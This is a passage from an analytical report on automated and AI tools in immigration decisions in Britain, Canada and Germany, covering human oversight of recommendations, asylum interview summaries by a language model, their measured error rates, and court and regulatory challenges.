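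An agency could estimate *h* directly by putting recommendations it knew to be wrong into officers' ordinary work, unmarked, and counting how many they rejected. A colleague would have to intercept any that officers accepted before anyone acted on them. The sample needs to be fairly large. If officers caught 12 of 20 planted errors, the true rate could plausibly lie between 39% and 78%, whereas catching 60 of 100 would narrow the range to between 50% and 69%. Adding recommendations known to be correct would let the agency estimate *f* and identify officers who reject recommendations at random.

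The test can also detect selective adherence if the agency plants the same error in files that differ only in nationality, much as the Dutch researchers changed a teacher's surname. The agency would then compare catch rates by nationality, because an overall rate would not show whether officers corrected the error for Canadians but accepted it for Nigerians.

Testers can plant mistakes in a tool's recommendations to see whether officers catch them, but only where somebody knows the right answer. For example, they can base a recommendation on the false claim that a valid visa has expired, but they can't plant a wrong prediction about whether someone will abscond, because nobody knows which predictions are wrong.

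Blind review is more useful for those cases. The agency would assign files at random to two groups of officers and show the recommendation to only one group. Suppose the tool recommends detention in every file, and officers detain 95% of people when they see the recommendation and 70% when they don't. Seeing the recommendation has then raised the detention rate by 25 percentage points. This would contradict any claim that the tool merely confirms what officers would have decided anyway, though it would not prove the recommendations wrong. Random assignment matters because officers often disagree about the same file even without software, so a few differing decisions would prove nothing.

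The Home Office may already have material for an easier test. When it corrects a record with the wrong name or immigration status, it could check whether IPIC had made a recommendation based on the faulty record and what the official did with it. Each such case is an accidental test of whether officials catch errors, like the hotline's wrong scores. The department would need to have kept the original data, the recommendation and the official's response.

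Keeping these records also raises a data protection problem. Privacy International objects that the department may hold some IPIC data for at least five years after deleting a person's other data, for purposes the group considers dubious. Deleting the IPIC data sooner would protect privacy but could destroy evidence that officials had accepted a wrong recommendation. A reasonable compromise would be for the department to keep a small sample, with names removed, that only auditors could open.

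### The August 2025 complaint

On 18 August 2025 Privacy International complained about both tools to the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), Britain's data protection regulator. Several of the legal claims in its *Complaint against the UK’s automated recommendation tools in immigration operations* concern secrecy, excessive use of personal data and the missing impact assessment for the EMRT. Another is that officers' review is inadequate, so the department may in some cases be making decisions by software alone. Data protection law restricts such decisions when they seriously affect someone, so a careless review could make a decision unlawful even though an official had formally approved it.

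The Home Office usually answers that people make the decisions, and it also says that keeping details of IPIC secret stops migrants gaming the tool. Privacy International replies that nobody could manipulate the tool just by knowing what kinds of recommendation it makes. This reply is convincing for a list of decision types, but less so for the detailed rules. Neither argument about secrecy is relevant to whether officials read the files. Computer Weekly asked the department to comment on the complaint, but its article contains no response.

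Privacy International wants the regulator to order the Home Office to stop processing data with the two tools, or at least to make it comply with the law. The group had some success with an earlier complaint about GPS tagging. The ICO (2024) ordered the department to update its policies and privacy information for data left over from a tagging pilot, and warned that any future processing on the same basis would break the law.

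The new complaint has no reported outcome. A 2025 Computer Weekly headline said the ICO was investigating, but the article describes only the filing, and Privacy International's case page lists no decision. If the ICO upholds the complaint, it could tell the Home Office to require a reason for every acceptance as well as every rejection. Officials could meet that requirement with a stock sentence, like the standard line about routing that visa officers wrote in 19 of the 100 files Neal's inspectors read. An order to test officials with planted errors and publish the share they catch would be harder to satisfy with paperwork alone.

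## What happens when software summarises the asylum interview?

IPIC and the tagging tool make recommendations that an official can see and reject, but the two text generators the Home Office gives its asylum caseworkers produce only prose. A fault in that prose can affect a decision without leaving auditors any accepted or rejected recommendations to count.

### Two tools built on one language model

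All asylum caseworkers have had the Asylum Policy Search tool since July 2025. A caseworker types a question into a chat window, for instance about how the police in one country treat a religious minority. The tool finds relevant passages in the Home Office's country policy notes and writes an answer. The Asylum Case Summarisation tool summarises interview transcripts, which can run to 50 pages or more. It went live on 27 April 2026, according to Norris.

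Open Rights Group says both tools use GPT-4o, a model that OpenAI released in 2024 and the Home Office accesses through Microsoft's cloud service. To produce a summary, the model receives the transcript and a prompt, which is a set of written instructions on what to extract and how to set it out. The wording of the prompt can affect which parts of a person's story the summary includes, and Alsherif and Deen report that the Home Office has refused to disclose the prompt.

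Open Rights Group notes that the department has also said the summary tool "does not learn and change based on use". That makes the tool easier to test, because its behaviour should stay much the same until somebody changes the model or the prompt. It also means that later summaries do not improve when a caseworker spots a missing fact.

### How an omission can reach a decision

In an invented case, a man tells his interviewer that police arrested him at an opposition rally. The table shows two of his answers next to an invented summary.

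| Transcript (invented) | Summary (invented) |
|---|---|
| Answer 14: "They held me for two days in March and then let me go. I left the country in August." | The claimant was detained for two days in March and released. He left the country in August. |
| Answer 61: "I stopped sleeping at home after March. I stayed with my aunt. In July they came to the house for me and took my brother instead." | (nothing) |

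Both sentences in the summary are true. A caseworker who starts with them may notice five apparently quiet months between the man's release and his departure, and wonder why someone in danger waited so long. They then read the transcript with that doubt in mind. Answer 61 would resolve it, but it comes many pages after answer 14, and a tired reader who thinks they know the story can miss it. The refusal letter might state that he had lived at home until August without further trouble. No software scored him or recommended refusal, and the caseworker wrote the letter in good faith.

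A false detail can also make the applicant seem dishonest. If the summary placed him at his brother's house after March, while his written statement mentioned his aunt's, the caseworker would see a contradiction that the software had introduced.

A caseworker who reads the whole transcript carefully would catch both faults. The Home Office has twice tried to measure how often this happens, though only in part.

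### What the 2024 pilots measured

The Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025) describes a separate pilot for each tool. Each pilot took place in two decision-making units that the department chose because they were available, and caseworkers logged their own times.

| | Interview summaries | Policy search |
|---|---|---|
| Period in 2024 | May to June, September to October | October to December |
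| Caseworkers with the tool | 60, then 45 | 50 |
| Caseworkers without it | 15 in each phase | 30 |
| Cases logged with and without | 334 and 95 | 270 and 214 |
| Average time saved per case | 23 minutes | 37 minutes |
| Survey replies analysed | 26 | 39 |
| Would keep using the tool | 65% | 54% |

The 23 minutes were a 32% saving, which implies that reviewing a transcript took about 72 minutes without a summary and 49 with one.

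In the pilot, technical specialists read every summary before a caseworker saw it. They withdrew the 9% they judged inaccurate or incomplete, and those cases went ahead without the tool. The pilot therefore tested the software together with human screening, and the 23 minutes do not include the specialists' time. When the department gave the tool to all caseworkers, it no longer had specialists check every summary.

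Critics and ministers have both quoted another result, that 23% of users were not fully confident in the summaries. This figure appears to come from the survey and, if so, represents six of 26 people. Another six people answered a second survey, but the evaluators excluded their responses because there were so few. The six users who were not fully confident were judging summaries that the specialists had already passed. Only 42% of respondents thought the summaries contained the right amount of information, although 77% said they helped them understand a case quickly.

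The department also checked whether the summaries affected decisions. Reviewers assessed a sample with Calibre, its usual quality assurance tool, and passed a similar proportion of decisions in both groups. None of their reasons for failing a decision concerned the summaries. This is mildly reassuring about summaries that specialists have already approved, but it cannot show what happens when a caseworker receives one of the 9%.

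Evaluators interviewed 11 caseworkers, and none thought that a summary had influenced their decisions. But people are bad at noticing that kind of influence, and the caseworker in the invented example would sincerely have denied it too.

### Where the 23 minutes come from

If caseworkers still read all the evidence, it is unclear how the summaries save time. The newsletter writer Illingworth (2026), in *The Home Office Is Using AI to Summarise Asylum Interviews*, points out that the 23 minutes saved had been spent reviewing the transcript, so the summary saves time only to the extent that caseworkers read it instead of the transcript.

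A caseworker may read a transcript once before making a decision and return to it several times while writing the letter. A summary could shorten those later visits without replacing the first reading, and some pilot users did describe it as a refresher. But the department did not measure how much of each transcript people read. It could have recorded which pages they opened and for how long, at least for transcripts on screen. This would have shown whether caseworkers saved time by rereading less or by reading less of the transcript in the first place.

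Page references would also help. The pilot summaries did not show where in the transcript a fact came from, because the designers wanted to keep the software simple. Some caseworkers said they saved little time as a result. With a reference beside each sentence, they could check a doubtful statement in seconds. References would help less for the man in the invented example, because his summary has no sentence about July to attach one to.

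### The checks after the rollout

From April to July 2026, Home Office specialists checked 203 summaries from live use and failed 45 of them (22%) at a first assessment. At a second stage they examined 56 summaries and failed 30. Open Rights Group published the results in October, after a six-month investigation using parliamentary questions, ministers' letters and information requests.

According to Illingworth, a summary went to the second review only if it had failed the first or a specialist had flagged it. The second figure therefore does not mean that more than half of all summaries are bad. The 56 summaries in that review would then be the 45 failures and 11 others. Since 139 summaries passed outright, that leaves eight unexplained.

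The number of failed summaries depends on what the second review was for. If it was a second opinion that overruled the first, the specialists confirmed 30 bad summaries, or 15% of the sample, and must have reversed at least 15 of the 45 original failures. That would mean that people who know the work well often disagree about what makes a summary unfit to use. If a failure at either stage counts, the total is between 45 and 56, or 22% to 28%. According to EIN's *Open Rights Group raises concerns over Home Office AI asylum tools*, Open Rights Group gives both 22% and 15%. The group also notes that the procedure was unclear.

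If the specialists drew the 203 summaries at random, the failure rate for all summaries is plausibly between 17% and 28% at the first stage and between 11% and 20% at the second. It is not known whether they did. The true rates could be lower if they picked long or difficult interviews, and higher if they picked easy ones.

The department checked only 0.3% of summaries, a figure campaigners have emphasised. The small share barely affects the precision of the estimate, because a random sample of 203 is about equally precise whether it comes from 7,000 summaries or 70,000. It matters much more for the people whose summaries nobody checked. In the pilot, specialists withdrew the bad summaries, but in live use nearly all of them go straight to a caseworker.

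The 0.3% is also an estimate, because the department has not disclosed how many summaries it produced. The figure of 70,000 comes from multiplying an average caseload of 17,515 a month by four, but the tool went live only on 27 April, which leaves just over three months and about 55,000 cases. Even that may be too high, because the Home Office gave initial decisions to fewer than 10,000 people a month in the year to June 2026. One summary per decision at that pace would make about 30,000 summaries, of which the department would have checked 0.7%. At a failure rate of 15%, more than 4,000 would still have been unfit to use.

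### Why 22% and 9% don't measure the same thing

The checks in the pilot and in live use applied different standards, so comparing their results, as Open Rights Group does, doesn't show that the tool got worse. In the pilot, specialists withdrew a summary if it was inaccurate or had information missing. The Home Office explained in September that, in live use, a summary fails if specialists find it "not useful as a case-orientation aid" or score it 2 or less for consistency, meaning agreement with the facts in the transcript.

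Relevance, one of the marking form's three other criteria, covers whether the summary left out the most important facts from the interview. Specialists score it, but Illingworth found that a low relevance score cannot by itself fail a summary. The invented summary above agrees with the transcript and gives a caseworker a quick idea of the case, so it could pass even though the missing answer might decide the claim. A specialist might still call a summary useless because so much was missing, so omissions could still affect whether it passes.

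The live standard is therefore looser than the pilot's on omissions and perhaps stricter on usefulness. The reviewers and cases may also have differed, since the pilot covered only two units. The 9% also has a margin of error. The department did not publish the number of summaries behind it, but if there were about 350, the plausible range is 6% to 12%. The gap between the 9% and the second-stage rate of 15% could be partly chance. The 22% is harder to explain by chance, though a change of standard might explain it.

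None of these figures shows whether a caseworker refused anyone because of a bad summary. The department could begin to find out by checking whether the decision letters repeat the faults in the failed summaries from its own sample. It would also need to look for facts missing from both the summary and the letter.

The department's other safeguards would probably not reveal the problem. Its regular quality checks cover whether the caseworker considered all the documents, but not the summary itself. Caseworkers can report a bad summary to an email inbox, which received seven reports in four months. Even if the tool failed far less often than it did in the sample, seven would be a tiny fraction of the bad summaries. Caseworkers may have corrected faults without reporting them, or may not have noticed them.

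### Less is known about the policy search tool

In the pilot of the search tool, users reported that it gave enough information and references for 82% of queries, and 79% of survey respondents were confident that its answers reflected the policy notes accurately. Critics often cite the 5% who were not confident, which amounts to two people out of 39.

But users' satisfaction is weak evidence that the tool is accurate, because they turn to it when they don't already know the answer. Suppose that, according to a country note, people can generally move to the capital safely, except for single women without relatives there. If the tool's answer left out that exception, it would still look complete to a caseworker who had never read the note. Caseworkers must open the full document before relying on it, and those who do can find the exception.

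An interview summary affects one claimant or family, but a misleading answer about a country could affect many if caseworkers ask similar questions and get similar replies. Outsiders can check the country answer more easily, though, because the country notes are public. A lawyer who sees a wrong statement in a refusal letter can check it against the notes without knowing that software was involved.

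Betty de G. (2026), in *Une Marocaine demande l'asile, Londres lui oppose un rapport fantôme*, describes a case from July 2026 in which Britain had refused asylum to a Moroccan woman and her child. The refusal relied on a supposed official note stating that they could safely return to Morocco, but a senior judge found that the note had probably never existed. Language models are known for inventing references, but this doesn't establish that one invented this note, since a caseworker can also misname or misremember a document.

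In April 2026 Norris told Parliament that specialists and the department's country policy team were still testing the search tool. By August the testing had stopped, as Anna Turley, who succeeded Norris as minister, confirmed in a letter. EIN reports that the search tool has no ongoing checks like those on the summaries.

### Do some claimants get worse summaries?

An average error rate could hide large differences between groups. Interpreted answers may be harder to summarise than fluent ones, and a model might emphasise the same facts differently depending on the claimant's religion or nationality. In the summary pilot, outcomes for the most common nationality did not differ significantly between caseworkers with and without the tool, but the numbers were too small to test every other characteristic. The Home Office says it has completed equality assessments for both tools but has not published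 them.

Mohammad and Sheikh (2026), in *MIRAGE*, propose a more direct test. They give six language models, including GPT-4o, pairs of refugee case files that are identical except for a phrase revealing the person's religion, and compare the summaries. They describe the draft's numerical results as placeholders, so it provides no evidence of bias yet.

The design would also need to separate bias from ordinary variation in the model's output. One of the measures counts the size of each difference whichever group it favours, so a model that gives slightly different output every time it runs would score above zero without any bias. Running the same file repeatedly would show how much of the difference comes from this variation. The Home Office could apply the method to its own prompt, which outsiders cannot do while the prompt is secret.

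### Fewer decisions since April

Asylum decisions have become slower nationally, although the main argument for the tools is speed. According to Open Rights Group's analysis, caseworkers made about 42% fewer initial decisions per month from April 2026 than in the same period of 2025. The average time between interview and decision rose by 29%.

These correlations do not show that the summary tool slowed anyone down. Staff numbers, the mix of nationalities and government policy can all change the number of decisions. Clearing old claims can even raise the average wait, because each one adds a long wait to the average when caseworkers decide it.

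The saving from the pilot is also too small to have much effect on such totals. Saving 23 minutes on each of 10,000 decisions a month would free about 3,800 hours, roughly the working time of 27 full-time caseworkers. That would be useful if the summaries were sound, but a claim spends most of its time waiting in a queue. We can't tell from the 2026 figures whether caseworkers still saved 23 minutes per decision outside the pilot. To find out, the department would have to repeat the comparison with a control group, and its own evaluators recommended a full evaluation after deployment.

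### The barristers' opinion and the department's answer

The March 2026 legal opinion for Open Rights Group, by barristers Robin Allen, Dee Masters and Joshua Jackson, predates the live checks. EIN's *Legal opinion argues Home Office’s use of AI in determining asylum claims* sets out their reasoning. British law requires a caseworker to take account of all the relevant evidence. A caseworker who relied on a summary that left out answer 61 might fail to do so, and one who relied on a false detail might base the decision on a material error of fact. Either mistake could make a refusal unlawful.

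The rule that caseworkers must read everything answers the first point, if they follow it. To win, a claimant would probably have to show from the refusal letter that the caseworker had overlooked something, which is difficult without having seen the summary. The barristers therefore argue that fairness entitles claimants to receive the output so that they can correct it.

Public bodies must also make reasonable enquiries before they act, which lawyers call the Tameside duty. The barristers consider that the Home Office may be under a heightened form of this duty, and that it risks a breach if it has not properly examined the tools' accuracy, their effect on decisions, the risk of discrimination and whether something other than AI could save as much time. The department can point to its pilots, and judges usually give officials some latitude over how much to investigate. But the barristers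 had only the pilot's 9% figure, and the live results strengthen their case, because learning of a 22% failure rate gives the department more reason to look further. The opinion, which is advice to a campaigning client rather than a court ruling, also raises the duty to consider equality, and data protection law, because the summaries contain details of religion, politics and sexual orientation.

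The Home Office responded with its usual assurance that officials make the decisions, in a statement published by The Independent. When an MP asked about error rates in April, Norris gave the pilot figures and said the Cabinet Office's evaluation specialists had agreed the methods. Ministers also cite the quality checks, the feedback inbox and the specialists' sampling as evidence that the department monitors the tools. Only the sampling compares summaries with what claimants said, and its results have been the least reassuring.

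The department plans no independent audit because it says the tools are still at an early stage. Open Rights Group reported on 12 October that no independent inspection had taken place either, though the borders inspectorate has reportedly shown interest in the tools. Inspectors with access to the files could compare the failed summaries with the transcripts and decision letters to see whether the caseworkers had found what the software left out.

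## Can the person affected find out about the tool and challenge it?

The man in the invented asylum case could have told his caseworker that the summary left out the police visit in July, but only if he had seen the summary. To challenge a decision because software distorted it, a person needs notice that officials used a tool, a copy of its output, and evidence that the output affected the decision. They also need a court willing to examine more than the officer's written reasons. Canada has the most case law on this. Its Federal Court has dealt with visa software in at least ten rulings since 2023.

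### Most applicants never learn what the software did

In 2018, Canadian visa officers began using Chinook, the Excel-based program that gathers an applicant's details in one place. Most immigration lawyers first heard of it in July 2021, according to *Lack of clarity on how immigration officials use automated tools* (Mach, 2026). After IRCC refused Abigail Ocran a study permit, she complained in court that its reasons were contradictory and sounded inhuman. An IRCC manager then described Chinook in an affidavit and confirmed that officers had used it on her application.

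Some officers now mention Chinook in their notes, but the use of triage models is harder to trace. Yameena Ansari, a lawyer interviewed for New Canadian Media's *Canada says a human always decides your visa*, said the records applicants can obtain contain no simple note of whether automated triage played a part. Applicants also have no formal way to challenge the category a model put them in. Zeynab Ziaie Moayyed, another lawyer, has seen risk indicators mentioned in officers' notes only a handful of times in thousands of cases. These indicators may be rare, or officers may not write them down.

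IRCC replies that it publishes impact assessments and a register of its AI tools, gives written reasons for refusals and lets people ask it to reconsider. Researchers at the University of Toronto compared one of those assessments with thousands of Reddit posts in which applicants tried to work out from other people's results how much money they needed in the bank or whether owning property helped. The posts illustrate a limit of impact assessments, which explain how a system works but not what it did with an individual applicant's file. The posts can't show how many applicants are confused or whether their guesses are right.

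### Judges review the reasons, whatever the software

In the Federal Court case *Haghshenas v. Minister of Citizenship and Immigration* (2023), an Iranian man challenged the refusal of a work permit to start a lift installation business. An officer in Ankara had refused him partly because his business plan forecast first-year profits of over $540,000 without evidence of any potential clients. Haghshenas argued that Chinook had produced the decision.

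Justice Henry Brown found that an officer had made the decision. Brown accepted that artificial intelligence had assembled some of the input, although IRCC says Chinook contains none. He thought this made no difference, because the court had to judge whether the decision was reasonable "whether or not artificial intelligence was used". Under Canadian law, a decision is reasonable if its reasons are coherent and fit the facts and the law. Visa applicants are also entitled to only a low level of procedural fairness, because they have no unqualified right to enter Canada.

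This approach can help applicants because they don't have to prove anything about the software if the reasons are bad. *Chinook and the limits of automation in Canadian immigration decision-making* (Karas and Asadi, 2026) describes two such cases from 2023. In *Safarian*, an officer had refused a study permit in stock phrases that seemed to come from Chinook, and the judge set the refusal aside as illogical. In *Khosravi*, the officer had not properly answered the applicant's explanation of her study plan. The judge did not find that Chinook had caused this, but warned that a decision may be unreasonable if a tool gives the officer a truncated view of the application.

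The Federal Court took the same approach in *Ilyas v. Minister of Citizenship and Immigration* (2025). Imran Ilyas, who ran an educational institution in Pakistan, wanted to visit Canada to explore opening a similar business. The officer wrote that this purpose was "insufficiently substantiated" but did not explain why. Ilyas noticed that three entries in his file had the same timestamp, 4:47:48 pm, and argued that no human had been involved.

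Justice Darren Thorne rejected that argument for lack of evidence and noted that the file contained an officer's identification number. Identical times are weak evidence, because a computer system may save several entries at once. Ilyas still won. The government's lawyers suggested the officer might have wanted an itinerary or similar documents, but the judge refused to supply reasons the officer had not given.

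### A 1,105-page affidavit about Chinook

The most thorough attempt to have a judge review the software itself was *Mehrara v. Minister of Citizenship and Immigration* (2024), in Canada's Federal Court. Fatemah Mehrara, an Iranian with a degree in chemical engineering, had a place on a management course in Canada and planned to take her son with her. An officer doubted that she would go home and thought her study plans were illogical.

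Her lawyers filed a 1,105-page affidavit, including 1,046 pages of exhibits, from Will Tao, an immigration lawyer who researches government automation. The lawyers argued that the official record of the case was incomplete without the material Chinook had produced. They also asked the court to stop presuming, in all cases where Chinook was used, that the officer had considered all the evidence.

Justice Michael Battista admitted the parts of the affidavit that explained the technology and gave no weight to the parts that argued the case. He then rejected both requests. Mehrara's lawyers had asked for three kinds of material:

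- **Working notes.** An officer makes these while going through a file, much like sticky notes. Battista held that a court reviews the reasons an officer finally gives, not earlier thoughts.
- **Risk indicators.** These warn officers about trends that the department has detected. The case system recorded none for Mehrara, and the officer testified that she didn't know what they were.
- **The spreadsheet.** Apart from the working notes, it contained only information that was also in the main case system.

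Mehrara won on other grounds. The officer had not explained why taking her son, while her husband stayed in Iran, would weaken her reasons to return. The officer also had not addressed her detailed account of how the course would help her run a production business. Battista concluded that he needed nothing from Chinook to find these errors.

Battista treated Chinook's material as irrelevant because the error Mehrara had shown was unconnected to it. That is a sound way to decide one case, but it makes the software very hard to examine, because an applicant who suspects a hidden error will often need the material to show that the error exists.

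The department was also deleting Chinook's material every day. Mehrara's lawyers had not applied for an order to produce it because they believed nothing was left. Battista wrote that daily deletion "may not reflect best practice" and that the record might be inadequate in another case, particularly one with risk indicators, but did not order the department to keep the files.

*Reviewing the Use of Artificial Intelligence*, a post on the legal blog Administrative Law Matters, takes the ruling to mean that applicants can learn "not much at all" about such tools in court. A department need not explain its technology unless something in the officer's reasons suggests that a tool made the decision unreasonable or unfair, and the blogger knew of no case where that had happened. The post advises critics to focus on access-to-information requests and new legislation.

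### "Clear evidence" that applicants rarely have

Later rulings have confirmed how much an applicant must prove, including two discussed in Mondaq's *How to challenge a legal decision made with AI*. In *Espinosa Cotacachi* (2024), a woman argued that an officer must have relied on Chinook because he had refused her and her relatives in similar words. The judge found it natural that applications based on the same documents would get similar answers, and said that different reasons would have been more worrying. In *Pjetracaj* (2025), the applicant could not show that the officer had used Chinook. The court added that using Chinook raises no legal problem "in itself and without clear evidence".

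Judges have good reason to be wary of such claims, because otherwise every refused applicant could overturn a decision just by naming a program. But Karas (2026) points out in *AI and accountability* that applicants have to show how the technology affected their case and often cannot get the information they need to do so. Mondaq's article suggests they may have to hire a computer expert. Mehrara had expert evidence and cross-examined the officer, but the judge still called her concerns speculative.

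Lawyers must tell the court when they use AI to draft a visa applicant's argument, but the department has no similar duty to tell the applicant how its models sorted the application. In *Hussein* (2025), which Karas also describes, an applicant's lawyer filed legal authorities that an AI research tool had invented, and admitted using the tool only after the court had asked several times. The judge held that lawyers must disclose such use and check the output, and that the lawyer's conduct justified an order for costs.

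### When the refusal itself contains something false

Applicants are not usually told that a tool was used, but one refusal letter in February 2026 did disclose it. Kémy Adé, a French health scientist at McMaster University, had applied for permanent residence. IRCC replied that her duties did not match the work experience she claimed. *When AI gets it wrong* (Powell, 2026) relates the Toronto Star's account of the letter, which credited her with wiring control circuits and building robot panels. She had never done or claimed to have done such work.

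The letter carried a disclaimer that the department had used generative AI in processing the application. Officials added that an officer had verified the generated content and that the AI had not made or recommended the decision, according to the Star excerpt in Slashdot's *Canada's Immigration Rejected Applicant Based On AI-Invented Job Duties*. Adé's lawyer blamed the AI for inventing the duties. The AI probably did invent them, but outsiders have not seen its output, and an officer could have mixed up two files. Either way, the officer's check failed, because anyone who compared the letter with her application should have noticed the difference.

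The department's other statements are hard to reconcile with the letter. In November 2024 the government told Parliament that IRCC used no external generative AI to support decisions on applications (openparliament.ca, 2024). IRCC has since told New Canadian Media that officers may not use such tools when deciding an application. Its practice may have changed after 2024, or the department may distinguish between summarising a file and deciding it. That distinction would not have helped Adé, whose refusal relied on the false description.

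IRCC reopened the file when her lawyer asked, so her case led to no court ruling on generated text. If it had reached the Federal Court, a judge could probably have used the existing approach to set the refusal aside because it contradicted the evidence, without finding out who or what had written the description.

The court did much the same with a false quotation in *Horvath* on 3 November 2026. A tribunal had taken away a man's refugee status, relying partly on a sentence it attributed to the Federal Court about whether criminal harassment is a serious crime. Justice Angus Grant found no such sentence in the court's rulings and sent the case back without needing to know where the quotation came from. Nobody argued that AI was involved, and the man's lawyer suspects carelessness (Mach, 2026, *Adjudicator relied on ‘phantom’ citation to remove refugee status*).

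### What a well-written refusal can hide

Applicants caught these errors because they could see them in the decision. But a triage label can change a decision even when the stated reasons contain nothing false. Suppose 200 visa applications contain similar, slightly doubtful bank statements, and software has marked 100 of the applications for closer scrutiny. Officers refuse 40 of the marked applications and 25 of the others. In every refusal, the officer accurately describes the bank statement and explains the doubt.

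A judge could find all 65 refusals reasonable, since the law often allows either outcome in a borderline case. Yet the mark may have led to about 15 extra refusals, and nobody could tell from the files which 15. To detect the effect, someone would have to compare the two groups, much as lawyers for detainees in New York compared release rates in *Velesaca*. A Canadian applicant who asked for such figures might be told that they are irrelevant to whether one officer's reasons make sense.

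Winning in court does not necessarily keep the software out of the applicant's case either. In both *Mehrara* and *Ilyas*, the court ordered a different officer to decide again, but did not order the department to take the application out of its usual systems. The new officer can refuse the application again with a better explanation.

Software that drafts reasons would weaken this form of review further. Judges treat an officer's reasons as evidence that the officer thought about the case. Chinook already offers officers ready-made refusal reasons to adapt, and their vagueness has helped some applicants win. A language model could write a fluent paragraph that mentions the applicant's course, savings and family, and this might satisfy a court even if the officer had barely read the file. Adé's letter was easy to attack because the invented duties were so far from her real job.

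### Germany's phone searches

The German courts could examine a digital tool more directly because the applicant knew what officials had done. From 2017, BAMF required asylum seekers without a valid passport to hand over their phones and passcodes, usually at registration. Software copied the data and produced a report showing, for example, the languages used in the applicant's messages and the countries the applicant had called.

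An Afghan woman who applied for asylum in 2019 sued over the search of her phone, with support from the Gesellschaft für Freiheitsrechte, a German civil rights organisation. She had no passport but had given BAMF an Afghan identity document and a marriage certificate. On 16 February 2023, the Federal Administrative Court ruled that the search was unlawful. The law allowed phone searches only if milder means were not enough, and BAMF had not properly considered those means. It could have examined her documents, checked official registers or asked the interpreter whether anything about her speech seemed unusual. After the ruling, BAMF could still search phones as a later step, but not routinely at registration.

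According to government figures for 2018 and the first half of 2019, more than half of the reports from these searches contained nothing usable, and about 2% contradicted what the applicant had said. The searches may still have deterred some people from lying, and some reports supported honest applicants. But finding so few contradictions made it harder to justify searching everyone's private messages before looking at their papers.

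The woman could challenge the search itself, because it was an intrusion with its own legal conditions, so she did not have to show that the phone report had affected her asylum claim. But people usually don't know when a triage model has put them in a slower queue.

In 2024, parliament changed the law to separate copying a phone's data from analysing it. BAMF gained more room to copy data early, but it may still analyse the data only if less intrusive means would not be enough. An asylum seeker without papers may therefore still have to hand over a phone at the start, even if there is never a good reason to analyse its data.

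### When a score counts as the decision

People can also object under Article 22 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which gives them a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly serious effects on them. The right has exceptions for some contracts, explicit consent, and decisions that a law authorises with suitable safeguards. People subject to solely automated decisions of this kind are entitled to meaningful information about the logic involved.

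Agencies can argue that the rule doesn't apply to them because an officer makes the decision. The Court of Justice of the European Union weakened this argument on 7 December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit-rating company. A bank had refused someone a loan after receiving a poor SCHUFA score. SCHUFA cited trade secrets and would explain its method only in outline. It also said the bank had made the decision.

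The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise the customer could not get an explanation, because the bank did not know how the score worked and the company that did know would not have to explain it. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score almost always led to refusal.

The ruling concerned a company and a bank, so it is less clear how it affects scores that an immigration office produces for its own staff. If the same test applies, figures on how often officers follow a tool become legal evidence. A score that officers almost always follow could count as the decision, even though an officer signs it. The old British visa ratings might not have met that test, since officers at Croydon refused only about half of the visitor applications marked red. In 2018 the German government could not say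 how many people BAMF had refused after an unsupportive report from its dialect software, so a claimant would struggle to show that officers relied heavily on it.

Britain has loosened its version of the rule. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, an organisation may generally take significant decisions without meaningful human involvement, as long as it tells people about the decision, lets them respond and contest it, and provides human intervention if they ask. Stricter limits remain for decisions based on sensitive information such as religion, health or political opinions, which asylum files usually contain. British courts may consider the SCHUFA ruling but do not have to follow it, because it came after Brexit.

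Under both European and British rules, applicants can lose rights when an officer takes part in the decision. If software alone decides a case, the applicant can demand an explanation and ask for a human to intervene. If an officer reviews the case, the department can say these rights don't apply, and the applicant then has to show that the officer's involvement was not meaningful. To do that, they would need to know how long the officer spent on the case and what was on the screen, which the department seldom discloses.

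### Does openness help people evade controls?

Freedom-of-information law might fill some of these gaps, but a requester in Britain got only part of what he wanted about IPIC, the Home Office's enforcement tool. In October 2023 he asked for its latest impact assessment, its training materials and the information officials see with each recommendation. He also asked whether it was used for visas, removal directions or bail. The dispute, described in the ICO's *Decision notice* (2024), lasted more than a year. The ICO had to issue a formal notice before the Home Office responded to its investigation, and the Home Office then released more of the documents.

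The Home Office said it did not use IPIC for the decisions he had listed. He objected that it still had not explained where it did use the tool. The department replied that his list did not cover all its casework and that it had answered the question literally. A requester in this position has to guess the right question without knowing how the system works.

The department withheld other details, saying people could use them to make their cases look like a low priority. It also feared that disclosing the filters would reveal which groups it planned to target. The requester gave the same reply as Privacy International, and added that to make a case look like a low priority, a migrant would need to know how much weight each factor carries and be able to change those factors.

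On 11 November 2024 the ICO sided with the Home Office. It had read the withheld passages in full and accepted that disclosure "would be likely" to help people evade controls, a lower standard than showing that it would. It also accepted that IPIC was not an automated decision-making tool and involved no profiling, partly because the user guides encourage staff to reject unsuitable recommendations, though the guides are not evidence of how often staff do so.

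The requester's reply is strongest for factors that people cannot change, such as nationality or age. It is weaker for an address or a pattern of reporting to the authorities, which someone might change to avoid attention. Canada's immigration department, IRCC, makes a similar argument and refuses to describe its fraud-detection techniques, according to Alota (2026), in *AI Reshaping Canada’s Immigration Fraud Battle*. A good reason to hide a particular warning sign does not necessarily justify hiding that a department uses a tool at all.

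The requester had also argued that Article 22 might entitle people to know the tool's logic. The ICO considered this mainly a complaint about data protection, not a reason to override the secrecy exemption, and noted that individuals can ask for the data held about them. But British law lets the Home Office withhold personal data if releasing it would be likely to harm immigration control, so it might refuse an individual's request on the same grounds.

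The objection should carry less weight when the department is telling the affected person why she was selected. Under freedom-of-information law, the regulator had to assume that anyone could read what the department released. If IPIC selected a woman because of a mistake in her record, telling her so would let her correct it and would reveal very little to anyone planning to evade controls. Lawyers could work out more of the rules by collecting many such notices, but the department could limit that risk by disclosing the fact it relied on and leaving out the weights and the other filters.

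## Which outside checks have changed what agencies do?

Applicants usually can't see how a tool handled their cases, so oversight depends largely on people outside the agency who can. Inspectors can read files, regulators can demand documents, and some governments require agencies to describe their software before using it. Such a check is worth having if it reveals a fault and leads the agency to make a lasting change in its practice, which few have done.

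### Britain's borders inspectorate

The chief inspector of borders and immigration works under the UK Borders Act 2007. Inspectors visit offices, read case files and interview staff. The Home Office publishes a reply to their recommendations but does not have to follow them. The inspector may look at individual cases to understand a general problem, but cannot take up one person's complaint or overturn a refusal.

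Bolt's 2017 report gave outsiders detailed figures on the Home Office's red, amber and green visa ratings and warned that the ratings could start to determine decisions. The Home Office kept using them for three more years and stopped only when it faced a court case. Campaigners did rely on the report when they attacked the tool.

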